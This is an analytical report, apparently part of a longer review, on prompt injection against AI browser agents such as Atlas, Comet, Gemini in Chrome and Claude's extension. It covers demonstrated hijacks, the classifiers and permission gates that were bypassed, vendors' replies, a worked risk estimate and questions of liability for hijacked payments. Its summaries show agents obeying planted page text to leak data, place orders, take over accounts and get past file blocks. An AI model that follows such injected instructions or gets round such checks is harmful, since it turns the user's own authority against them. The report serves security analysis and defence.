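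Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a related problem in agents' memories of past conversations. They showed Comet a series of test pages about the animals that a fictional Alice likes. When they asked it near the end of the study to name all the animals, Comet listed seven, drawn from earlier chats and pages. Atlas and Gemini in Chrome also mixed information from different sites.

A page can add a false statement to such a memory without injection, that is, without telling the agent to do anything. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing site that displays a false telephone number for a bank. The agent may recognise the site as fraudulent during the visit but repeat the number weeks later when the user asks how to call the bank. The researchers did not demonstrate this. In a University of Washington press release, Roesner suggested that agents mix up their sources when they compress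 what they have stored.

Limiting which sites an agent can access does little to protect it from false information planted in its memory. By the time the agent uses that information, it comes from the browser's records or the agent's own history, and its original source may be lost.

### Data theft between frames

Roesner and Kohlbrenner also carried out two complete thefts of data across origins in Atlas's agent mode. In one, a page stole the contents of a frame embedded in it, and in the other, a frame stole data from the page around it.

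The second version is more worrying because websites routinely let advertisers put frames on pages that contain private information, whereas they usually keep private information out of frames on other people's pages. The stolen information could include what the user had typed. Atlas's agent mode and Claude's extension could both read a password field that showed only dots on the screen.

Chrome, Comet and Claude's extension met the technical conditions for the same theft, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not find an injection that worked on them. They were testing what the browsers allowed an agent to do and did not try to develop sophisticated injections, so these negative results are weak evidence of safety. Zenity's attacks on all three products confirm this.

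### Ordinary scams and other tests of shipped browsers

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, which is separate from the University of Washington study, examines how agents handle tricks that criminals designed for people. It lists 20 attacks, including both traditional web threats and attacks on language models, and implements 18 of them. Ten of the traditional threats reappeared, often in a more harmful form, when an agent did the browsing. The researchers repeated 14 of the attacks on four major models from several companies, and the attacks worked there too, so switching to another company's model is unlikely to solve the problem.

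Some of the attacks in *WAAA!* contain no hidden instruction for an injection classifier to detect. In laboratory tests, University of Utah researchers exposed the same weakness with harmless-looking pop-ups.

In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported attacks on several browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The attacks ranged from spreading false information to leaking data between sites. The firm did not name the browsers because their makers had declined coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement in which a researcher and a company agree when to publish. Users therefore could not tell from the report whether their browser was affected.

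Artem Chaikin of Brave spoke at Black Hat a year after disclosing the Comet attack. According to a summary by Aviatrix (2026), a security vendor, he showed that Opera's AI browser, Comet and Atlas were still vulnerable to prompt injection, which could lead to data theft and account takeover. As defences, the browsers had added instructions to the model, tags around page content and requests for the user's approval. Chaikin's findings fit Willison's earlier objection that nobody had shown how a model could reliably separate page content from the user's words.

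### An attack that starts from an extension

The attacks described so far need only text on a web page, in an email or in an invitation, or at most a visit to the attacker's site. An attacker who gets the user to install a malicious browser extension starts from a much stronger position.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw of this kind in Chrome. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) describes how an extension with only basic permissions could hijack the Gemini panel and use it to reach the camera, the microphone, screenshots and local files. Google fixed the flaw in early January 2026, before Unit 42 published.

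The extension exploited a programming error and did not need to manipulate a model. Google could fix the error, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-0628, like any other software bug. But adding the agent had made the error more serious. A basic extension can't normally turn on a microphone, but the Gemini panel could, and the extension used the panel to do it.

### Which protections the attacks got past

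The table covers the attacks that researchers describe in enough detail. "None reported" means the researchers do not mention any such protection hindering the attack.

| Attack | Classifiers and the model's own caution | Limits on sites, addresses or files | Permission gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp messages, Atlas | Got past two classifiers | Sensitive-site check stopped early attempts, then allowed the visit | Got past the instruction to ask before sending |
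| Amazon order, Atlas | Got past the same classifiers | None reported | Never pressed the final button; Rufus placed the order |
| Local files, Comet | None reported | No block at first; later got past Perplexity's block twice | None reported |
| 1Password takeover, Comet | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Gmail, Drive and account takeovers, Claude's extension | Hid the harmful code from Claude | None reported | Worked in ask-first mode |
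| Local programs, Chrome and Edge | None reported | Got past blocks on localhost | None reported |
| Theft between frames, Atlas | The agent followed the page's instructions | Atlas could read frames from other origins | None reported |
| Gemini panel hijack, Chrome | Not involved | The barrier between extension and panel failed | None reported |

Zenity divides protections into soft boundaries, where a model judges whether something looks wrong, and hard boundaries, where code forbids it. In Zenity's view, an attacker can always try to persuade the model but has to find a way around the code. Its tests of Atlas support the distinction, since the researchers got past all four soft boundaries but never the block on purchases. They had no access to Atlas's code, however, and inferred from their failed attempts that the block was a fixed rule.

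The other rows show that hard boundaries can fail. Zenity itself described Perplexity's file block as a hard boundary, yet it was bypassed twice. A fixed rule protects only against what its author thought to include. The purchase block covered a button rather than the order itself, and the file block covered certain spellings of an address rather than the files themselves.

### Which browser held up best

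Reports of the Black Hat talk disagree about which AI browser did best. SC Media wrote that Chrome was the only one that did well, while Gulf News wrote that Atlas had the strongest protections.

Zenity Labs calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser it has tested. By design, Atlas kept its agent away from local files and localhost, and it checked pages and sensitive actions in several ways. SC Media, however, prefers Chrome, partly because Google fixed the problems Zenity reported. SC Media also says that the researchers could not make Gemini tamper with local files and had trouble getting it to open a malicious address.

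SC Media's point about files is doubtful, because Zenity reports that Gemini gave an attacker remote control of a computer through a Jupyter notebook, and someone with that control can normally read and change files. SC Media may have meant only that Gemini could not open files directly.

Some of SC Media's other details are wrong or differ from Zenity's. It says Atlas lasted 20 months, but the browser lasted less than ten. It also says Rufus swapped a cheap item for an Xbox, but in Zenity's account the order was for a tablet that Rufus called an Xbox.

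Neither ranking is based on running the same attacks the same number of times on every browser. Atlas appears to have had the most barriers and Google the best record of repairs, but that doesn't mean either browser was less likely to be hijacked.

### Fixes, refusals and bounties

Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity reported, according to SC Media, and it paid the researchers $1,000. It has offered up to $20,000 for serious breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. The other companies variously said they could not reproduce a flaw, did not think it worth fixing or already knew about it.

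Perplexity blocked access to local files in February 2026, after a 2025 report from Zenity. Zenity then reported two ways around the block. SC Media described the flaw as fixed in August.

Anthropic classed Zenity's reports as "informative", a label companies usually give to reports they do not plan to act on. SecurityWeek wrote in August that the findings remained unpatched. Newer Claude models have resisted far more injections in laboratory tests, which might make the attack less likely to succeed, but better training doesn't remove the extension's ability to run scripts.

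OpenAI received Zenity's report on 11 January and acknowledged it on 17 February. Zenity says there is no patch. OpenAI says it strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and carried them over to the ChatGPT app's browsing features. Both could be true, because an update can make an attack harder without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI shut Atlas down four days after the talk, and Zenity does not report testing the app that replaced it.

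The University of Washington researchers gave all seven makers more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied helpfully. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack, even though the paper describes the data theft from Atlas as a full proof of concept. The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not replied, but the university's later press release says Perplexity also declined the report. Anthropic and Firefox never responded.

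OpenAI's reason for declining would be more convincing if complete attacks reliably led to fixes. Zenity had a complete attack, and OpenAI replied that it was actively working on resistance to injection.

CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some makers described the behaviour as intended. Zenity partly agrees. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), a summary of another talk by the company's co-founder, calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities", and he told CTech that patches could not remove them. That claim is too broad, because Perplexity could remove Comet's access to local files, which few web tasks need. But no maker can patch away the agent's reading of strangers' text while it has access to the user's accounts, because that is what the product is built to do.

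Bounty programmes are also poorly suited to prompt injection. A company checks an ordinary bug report by repeating the steps to see whether the same failure occurs. An injection may work on one run and not the next, so an employee who tries it twice without success can honestly report that it does not reproduce.

### What a demonstration leaves open

A successful demonstration proves that a stranger's text can lead to the harmful result in a real product with its protections on, which a laboratory test of a bare model cannot prove. It does not measure how often the attack succeeds.

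Zenity's account suggests that its attacks sometimes failed. Atlas was much more likely to continue on a laptop than on a larger screen, because screen size affected how much of the page the classifier received at once. A comment that caught someone on a laptop might therefore have failed against someone using a big monitor.

Repeating each finished attack would have taken little extra work. Thirty successes in 30 runs, for example, would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that an attack worked more than 90 per cent of the time under those conditions. Knowing the success rate would help a browser maker decide what to fix first and let outsiders check whether an update had made a difference. It would matter less to an attacker who can post under hundreds of popular threads, since even a low rate can produce many victims.

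The age of the findings also limits them. Zenity reported its attacks on Claude and Atlas in December 2025 and January 2026 and presented them in August. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests in January and February. Makers have since released new models and changed their browsers.

Most of the researchers had something to gain from alarming results. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding the week of its talk, and Zenity (2026) uses the research, the investment and its products together to argue for buying agent security. Brave competes with the browsers Chaikin attacked. Palo Alto Networks sells a browser that it advertises as preventing attacks like the one Unit 42 found.

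The University of Washington researchers had no product to sell, but gifts from Microsoft partly funded their work, which could raise doubts about their placing Edge among the browsers with stronger security. However, they gave Brave and Firefox the same assessment, in each case because the assistant could do less. They published their test pages and prompts, so anyone can repeat the tests.

These interests affect which results get attention and how dramatic the wording is, but they give less reason to doubt that the attacks happened. Zenity published videos of the attacks on Atlas, and OpenAI acknowledged the report without disputing it. Google and Perplexity patched flaws that researchers reported.

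### Harm to real users

None of these disclosures identifies a user whom an attacker harmed through a browser agent. The WhatsApp contacts, the Amazon order and the emptied password vault all come from researchers' demonstrations.

OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, seems to contradict this because it describes the flaws as "causing significant harm" to users' privacy and property. But the entry is a machine-written summary of news about Zenity's talk and adds no reports of victims. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database would therefore include a conference presentation as a real attack.

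The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because a hijacked agent acts from the user's own browser and account, so its messages and purchases look like the user's. Someone who finds a strange order on Amazon would probably suspect a stolen password or card before a comment their agent had read on X. Browser makers are better placed to connect such cases, but none of the reports above includes figures from them.

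Low use may also have kept attackers away. Gulf News reports that adoption of browser agents is modest, partly because they are slow. A criminal who wants to reach many people still does better with ordinary phishing, which can reach anyone with an email account.

Criminals have begun to target other kinds of agents. Zenity's researchers found an active campaign that hid instructions in the skill files that coding agents load. The attackers copied legitimate skills, waited until the copies had a good record, and then added instructions to search developers' computers for passwords and access keys. The affected family of skills had more than a million installations before the companies hosting them removed the listings. That total is a poor measure of how many people lost anything, because not every installation led to a theft and some came before the attackers added the instructions.

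## Should agents be switched on for everyone while injection remains unsolved?

Agents that click and type are still opt-in in Chrome and Edge, though the makers offered them to more people throughout 2026. An agent on by default would act for anyone who typed a request, with nothing to buy, install or enable. The case for waiting until prompt injection has a reliable fix has four premises:

- Nobody can guarantee that a model will separate instructions from data.
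- The layers that makers add around the model reduce attacks without ending them.
- The agent holds the user's authority on every site where the user is signed in.
- Turning agents on by default exposes people who never weighed the risk, and makes attacks more profitable.

### No guarantee from the model

Companies that build browser agents accept that nobody can guarantee a model will resist prompt injection. On 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Two weeks earlier, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated". Chrome's guidance for agent developers stated on 9 June 2026 that the probabilistic nature of language models "makes it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". Its companion advice for website owners still said much the same after an update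 on 1 September.

One reply is that nobody can guarantee that a person will resist fraud either. OpenAI compares injection to online scams, and wants users to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague". But a trick that fools one colleague may not fool another, while millions of people can be running the same model. An attacker who finds wording that works can use it against all of them until the maker responds.

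A better objection is that the premise is only about the model, while the user relies on the whole browser. David C recommends limiting what the system can do with ordinary code, because such limits hold even when the model is fooled. He adds that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. The answer therefore depends on how much risk the browser's other defenses leave, even though no one can guarantee that the model will resist injection.

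### What the added layers leave

In laboratory tests, a strong classifier lowered a persistent attacker's success rate only from 94 to 84 per cent. In the product tests, researchers got past Atlas's classifiers, its check on sensitive sites and its instruction to ask before sending messages. David C warns developers against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, which attackers can evade by endlessly rewording an injection.

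Critics sometimes overstate how often attacks succeed in everyday use. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cites an old figure from Anthropic, that 11.2 per cent of injections succeeded against its Chrome extension, and argues that such a rate "across thousands of daily sessions is not a residual". But the rate is per injection, not per session, and most sessions probably never encounter an injection. The group argues more convincingly that an approval step is "a logging feature, not a control" if software can press the approve button.

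Some layers of defense stop particular attacks entirely. For example, an agent can't send email if the browser blocks it from opening webmail, whatever instructions a page contains. No one knows how often a persistent attacker would succeed against a complete, current browser, because the laboratory tests used simpler agents and the product tests gave no success rates.

The layers can also give a maker time to react. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an injection, so failed attempts to use a tool may reveal an attack early. That doesn't help if the attacker practises privately on an open model.

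### The user's authority

David C advises designers to assume that an injection gives an attacker the same power as direct access to the system's tools. For an agent in a signed-in browser, that power could include reading email, placing orders and resetting passwords.

Makers can reduce this authority, for example by running the agent without the user's accounts, but much of the agent's usefulness depends on it. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, OpenAI promotes its Chrome extension for tasks such as adding events to calendars and entering data into business systems. An agent without access to the user's accounts could do few of these tasks.

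### What changes when nobody has to choose

Parker writes that billions of people trust Chrome "to keep them safe by default". Someone who trusts Chrome that way has little reason to study the risks of a new button. OpenAI advised Atlas users to limit the agent's access to their accounts, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad requests, such as telling it to review their emails and do whatever is needed. People who went looking for an AI browser would be more likely to have read that advice than people who found an agent in the browser they already had.

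Opting in is weak evidence that someone weighed the risk, though, because people can click through a warning without reading it. Requiring users to opt in still keeps the agent off for people who never wanted it, including those least able to judge what it is doing.

Switching agents on by default can also make attacks more profitable, because a planted comment takes about the same effort to write whether ten agents read it or ten thousand. According to Chrome's guidance, attacks on the web are becoming more common, but it gives no figures. In December 2025, the OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* classed the problem as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported specific harm.

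More users also give the maker more chances to notice an attack. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its products worldwide and uses what it finds to train its defences. That helps the people an attacker would have reached later, but not the first victims.

David C cites SQL injection as a warning. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, even though developers had a complete fix to adopt, which prompt injection lacks. If browser makers turn agents on before prompt injection has a fix and a wave of attacks follows, they may have to withdraw features that people depend on.

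### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, told its clients in December 2025 that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists its reasons, including prompt injection, stolen credentials and expensive purchases made in error. Gartner also worried that employees would have an agent complete their security training, and complained that default settings "prioritize user experience over security".

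Gartner does not appear to have revised the advice since. Its analyst Dennis Xu repeated it in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*. A Japanese translation, *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), dates the text to January 2026. SC Media was still citing the December warning in August.

Xu's recommendation is less absolute than the headlines. He tells organisations to block AI browsers for now and run pilots once the technology is more secure. He says companies that go ahead anyway should choose employees who understand AI well and give the agent only low-risk tasks without sensitive data. He also expected that more agentic features would make Edge attractive to companies that already keep their data in Microsoft 365, and Microsoft has since added such features to Edge for Business.

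Thurrott's *Gartner* reports that the firm defines an AI browser by two features, an AI sidebar and an agent that can act on websites. Chrome with auto browse now appears to meet this definition, as does Edge for Business with Copilot Cowork. A company can easily ban Comet, but few would ban Chrome, so for mainstream browsers the practical equivalent of blocking is to switch off the agent by policy and keep the browser. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser protection, told Alger that companies need "hard guardrails", including limits on the sites an AI browser can reach.

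Gartner's clients have security departments that can carry out such advice, but people at home have to rely on the browser maker's default setting.

### The makers' case

Browser makers answer that all security reduces risk without removing it. Banks still issue cards despite fraud, and people still use email despite phishing. OpenAI says its aim is "materially reducing real-world prompt-injection risk", not eliminating it. Google, as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google explains Gemini in Chrome’s agentic browsing security, protections*, says it combines fixed rules with model-based defences "to make it difficult and costly for attackers to cause harm". Defences don't have to make attacks impossible if attacks cost more than they earn.

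The comparison with card fraud is useful, but agents lack some of the safeguards that cards have. Banks can measure fraud losses, reverse many payments and often refund the customer. No one can take back an email that an agent has leaked, and it is unclear who would refund a payment the agent made. The cost of an attack also deters attackers less when one good injection works against many people.

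Browser makers can also spread fixes quickly. OpenAI trained a new Atlas agent against attacks its own testing had found and gave it to every user. With security software that people must update themselves, some would remain exposed for months. But a quick update helps only if the fix works, and Zenity twice got past Perplexity's repair of Comet's file access. Automatic updates could also add agents to people's browsers as easily as they deliver fixes.

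Defenders of built-in agents can also argue that people will use agents even if browsers don't include them. OpenAI's extension can act on signed-in sites, is available on every ChatGPT plan and works in Edge, Brave and Opera as well as Chrome. International Business Times reported in October 2026 that the extension had about 7 million users, based on its Chrome store listing. If Google withdrew auto browse, some of its users would probably install a similar extension. Google controls both the browser and its agent, so it can enforce limits in the browser's code. Anthropic's extension, by contrast, could run scripts inside any open page.

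However, an agent built into the browser is not necessarily isolated. In its tests of AI browsers, Trail of Bits distinguished attacks that add a stranger's text to the conversation with the model from those that add private data from the user's sites. An agent that allows both, whether it is an extension or part of the browser, gives the same model the attacker's instructions and the user's private data.

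The larger problem is that this argument supports offering a good built-in agent to people who want one, but not turning it on for everyone else. Seven million people is well under 1 per cent of Chrome's users, so on this evidence the people who would "use agents anyway" are a small minority.

### An invented estimate of daily hijacks

A calculation with invented inputs can show where the two sides differ. Suppose people give browser agents 10 million tasks a day, and 1 in 10,000 encounters an injection meant to make the agent act, such as by sending a message or buying something. That makes 1,000 exposed tasks a day. If the injection succeeds in 2 per cent of them, attackers hijack 20 tasks a day, and if it succeeds in 30 per cent, they hijack 300. Neither total accounts for actions that a permission gate might block.

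Over a year, that would be 7,300 or 109,500 hijacked tasks. A person who gives the agent one task a day would, on average, have one hijacked about every 1,370 years at the lower rate and about every 91 years at the higher. A maker who calls the risk to each user tiny and a critic who points to thousands of victims can therefore both be right.

The two rates are close to measured ones. Anthropic measured 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, and BrowseSafe-Adapt reached 28.52 per cent against GPT-5.5 in attacks meant to change something in an application. BrowseSafe-Adapt's rate of 7.90 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 would give 79 hijacks a day. The tests differ too much for these figures to show more than a plausible range.

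Less is known about how often agents encounter injections. The table varies that input and keeps the 10 million tasks.

| Tasks that encounter an injection seeking an action | Hijacks a day at 2% | Hijacks a day at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 |

The three inputs are multiplied together, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold. The encounter rate matters most because it is the most uncertain. It could easily be 10 times too high or too low, a hundredfold range, while the two hijack rates differ by a factor of 15.

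As a rough check, the search of Common Crawl found about 1 injected page in 450,000, leaving out injections that only protected content or identified automated visitors. If a task involves 20 pages like those in the archive, about 1 task in 22,000 would encounter an injection, and some of those injections would not try to make the agent act. But agents also read email and social media, which the archive mostly lacks. BrowseSafe++ confirmed an average of about 150 live injected pages a day, but calculating a rate per task would require the number of tasks.

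OpenAI's and Google's accounts of their defences don't give an attack success rate, the number of tasks, or the share of tasks that encounter an injection. The makers are best placed to count tasks and flagged pages, but their counts would miss any injections their systems failed to detect.

How often agents encounter injections also depends on whether they are switched on by default. If the number of tasks doubled and nothing else changed, hijacks would double, but if attackers responded by planting twice as many injections per page, hijacks would quadruple. An estimate based on today's opt-in users would therefore probably understate the risk of turning agents on for everyone.

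Permission gates would lower the totals. In Yan's study, people using standing rules let through about 60 per cent of the actions outside the task. If a gate appeared every time and people approved injected actions at that rate, 12 or 180 hijacks a day would remain. The total also doesn't measure severity. Twenty unwanted grocery items matter much less than 20 emptied savings accounts, so a maker could reduce the harm substantially by keeping agents away from banks, even if the number of hijacks stayed the same.

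### Designs between off and on

A maker does not have to choose between an agent with full access and no agent at all.

| Design | What it prevents | What can still happen | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on, acting off | Unwanted purchases, messages and settings | The assistant gives a false answer | All errands |
| Logged out by default | Misuse of the user's accounts | The agent leaks details the user supplied for the task | Tasks that need an account, until the user signs in |
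| Permission for each site | Visits to sites the user did not approve | A stranger's text on an approved site hijacks the agent | Time spent on prompts |
| Opt-in for sensitive sites | Actions on the listed sites | The agent misuses an account on an unlisted site | A little convenience |

Google already separates reading from acting to some extent, but it does so by subscription tier rather than by risk. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported in August that Gemini could read and summarise pages for Android users across the United States, while only AI Pro and Ultra subscribers got auto browse, which lets Gemini act for them.

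An AI assistant that only reads web pages can still cost people money. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the London security think tank RUSI (2 December 2026), describes what happened after the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website. Fraudsters set up copies of the site, and ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers. A customer who trusted the answer could pay the fraudster directly, without an agent taking any action. An assistant that only reads is still much safer than an agent that acts, because the user has a chance to notice something odd about the shop before paying.

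Starting the agent logged out is the most direct way to limit its use of the user's authority. It could still compare hotels, collect specifications or fill a basket as a guest, and the user could sign in to one site when a task required it. OpenAI offered this option in Atlas and recommended it for tasks that didn't need an account, but users had to choose it. Fortune (2025) describes another compromise in Atlas, Watch Mode, which was meant to keep users aware and in control while the agent worked on sensitive sites. Watch Mode depended on the user being present, whereas a logged-out agent has no account to misuse even when unattended.

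Per-site permission suits tasks on one or two familiar sites. It works less well for webmail and forums, where strangers write much of the text. A shopping task could also require a permission prompt for every new shop.

Requiring opt-in for sensitive sites is a small burden, but how much it protects users depends on which sites are covered. Banks and medical sites are obvious candidates, and webmail belongs with them because it receives sign-in codes. Google already uses opt-in for some private data. Infobae's *Chrome podrá buscar en Gmail números de vuelo, pedidos y direcciones* (2026) reports that Chrome's new autofill can find order numbers, addresses and credit cards in a user's Gmail, but only after the user turns it on in Chrome's settings.

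David C cites a stricter rule, from a discussion between Willison and another developer, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it reads. A browser agent that had read a stranger's comment could then do only what the browser would allow that stranger to do, so it could not send the user's email. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the agent from finishing most tasks once it had read a page with a comment section.

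Users can also set their own limits. The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* suggests that users let the agent fill the basket but press "pay" themselves, and that they use a card with a low limit. The card caps the loss even if the user misses a bad purchase. Both precautions depend on the user knowing the risk, so they suit people who chose an agent better than people who had one switched on for them. EFR (2026), a paper from a European financial industry body, states that "Autonomy must be governed not default". It recommends giving agents only the access they need and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions.

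### Who bears the loss

If a hijacked agent pays a fraudster, the user may ask the bank for a refund. RUSI finds two possible routes to getting the money back in the UK, but a payment made by an agent fits neither well. In its example, a small business lets an agent settle invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details in hidden text, and the agent pays the money into that account.

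Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise. But a customer can consent in advance without approving each payment, so if a business's agent pays an altered invoice, the bank can argue that the business authorised the payment when it set up the agent. The business can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not whoever altered the invoice. According to RUSI, the rules don't make clear which of these the customer consents to.

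The other route, in force since October 2024, covers consumers, charities and very small businesses whom fraudsters trick into sending money themselves. The definition refers to a fraudster who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but in this case the fraudster deceived software. The payment may therefore fall outside both schemes, the first because it counts as authorised and the second because no person was deceived.

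Dunham, a British consumer lawyer, is less pessimistic in *Banks want AI to manage your money*. He says whether a customer gets a refund could depend on what permissions they gave and how the bank authenticated the payment. He thinks neither an automatic refund nor an automatic refusal would be right, but that customers shouldn't have to resolve the question themselves.

US officials have not settled who should be responsible either. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records Representative Bill Foster asking in June 2026 whether the law was ready for an agent's payment going wrong. In the autumn, a senator asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer. She took no definite position, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal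 on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been firmer in September, when he opposed exempting AI companies from liability and said they should be "liable for what they build and generate". His policy statement does not give customers a rule they can use to recover money.

Some US banks place the responsibility on customers who gave an agent access. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, says banks treat a purchase as the customer's responsibility once the customer has authorised the agent. Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, argues that agents should not have access to accounts yet, because one successful injection could empty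 them. The risk is real, though the institute has an interest in keeping other companies' software out of its members' systems.

Evidence would be a problem even under clear rules. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The browser maker may have records of the request, the pages and the agent's steps, but the customer has to persuade the bank. The agent itself cannot be held liable under US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains.

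Permission gates can prevent some losses, but they could shift others onto the user by making it harder to claim the money back. If a user pressed "approve" on a payment to an altered address, the bank has a better argument that the payment was authorised, even if the prompt didn't show where the address came from.

Payment rules also don't cover a leaked inbox or a message sent in the user's name. As long as users bear most of these losses, a browser maker can increase use by turning an agent on by default without bearing the losses from many of the agent's failures. Requiring the maker to refund hijacked payments would change that incentive and give it a reason to measure how often they happen.
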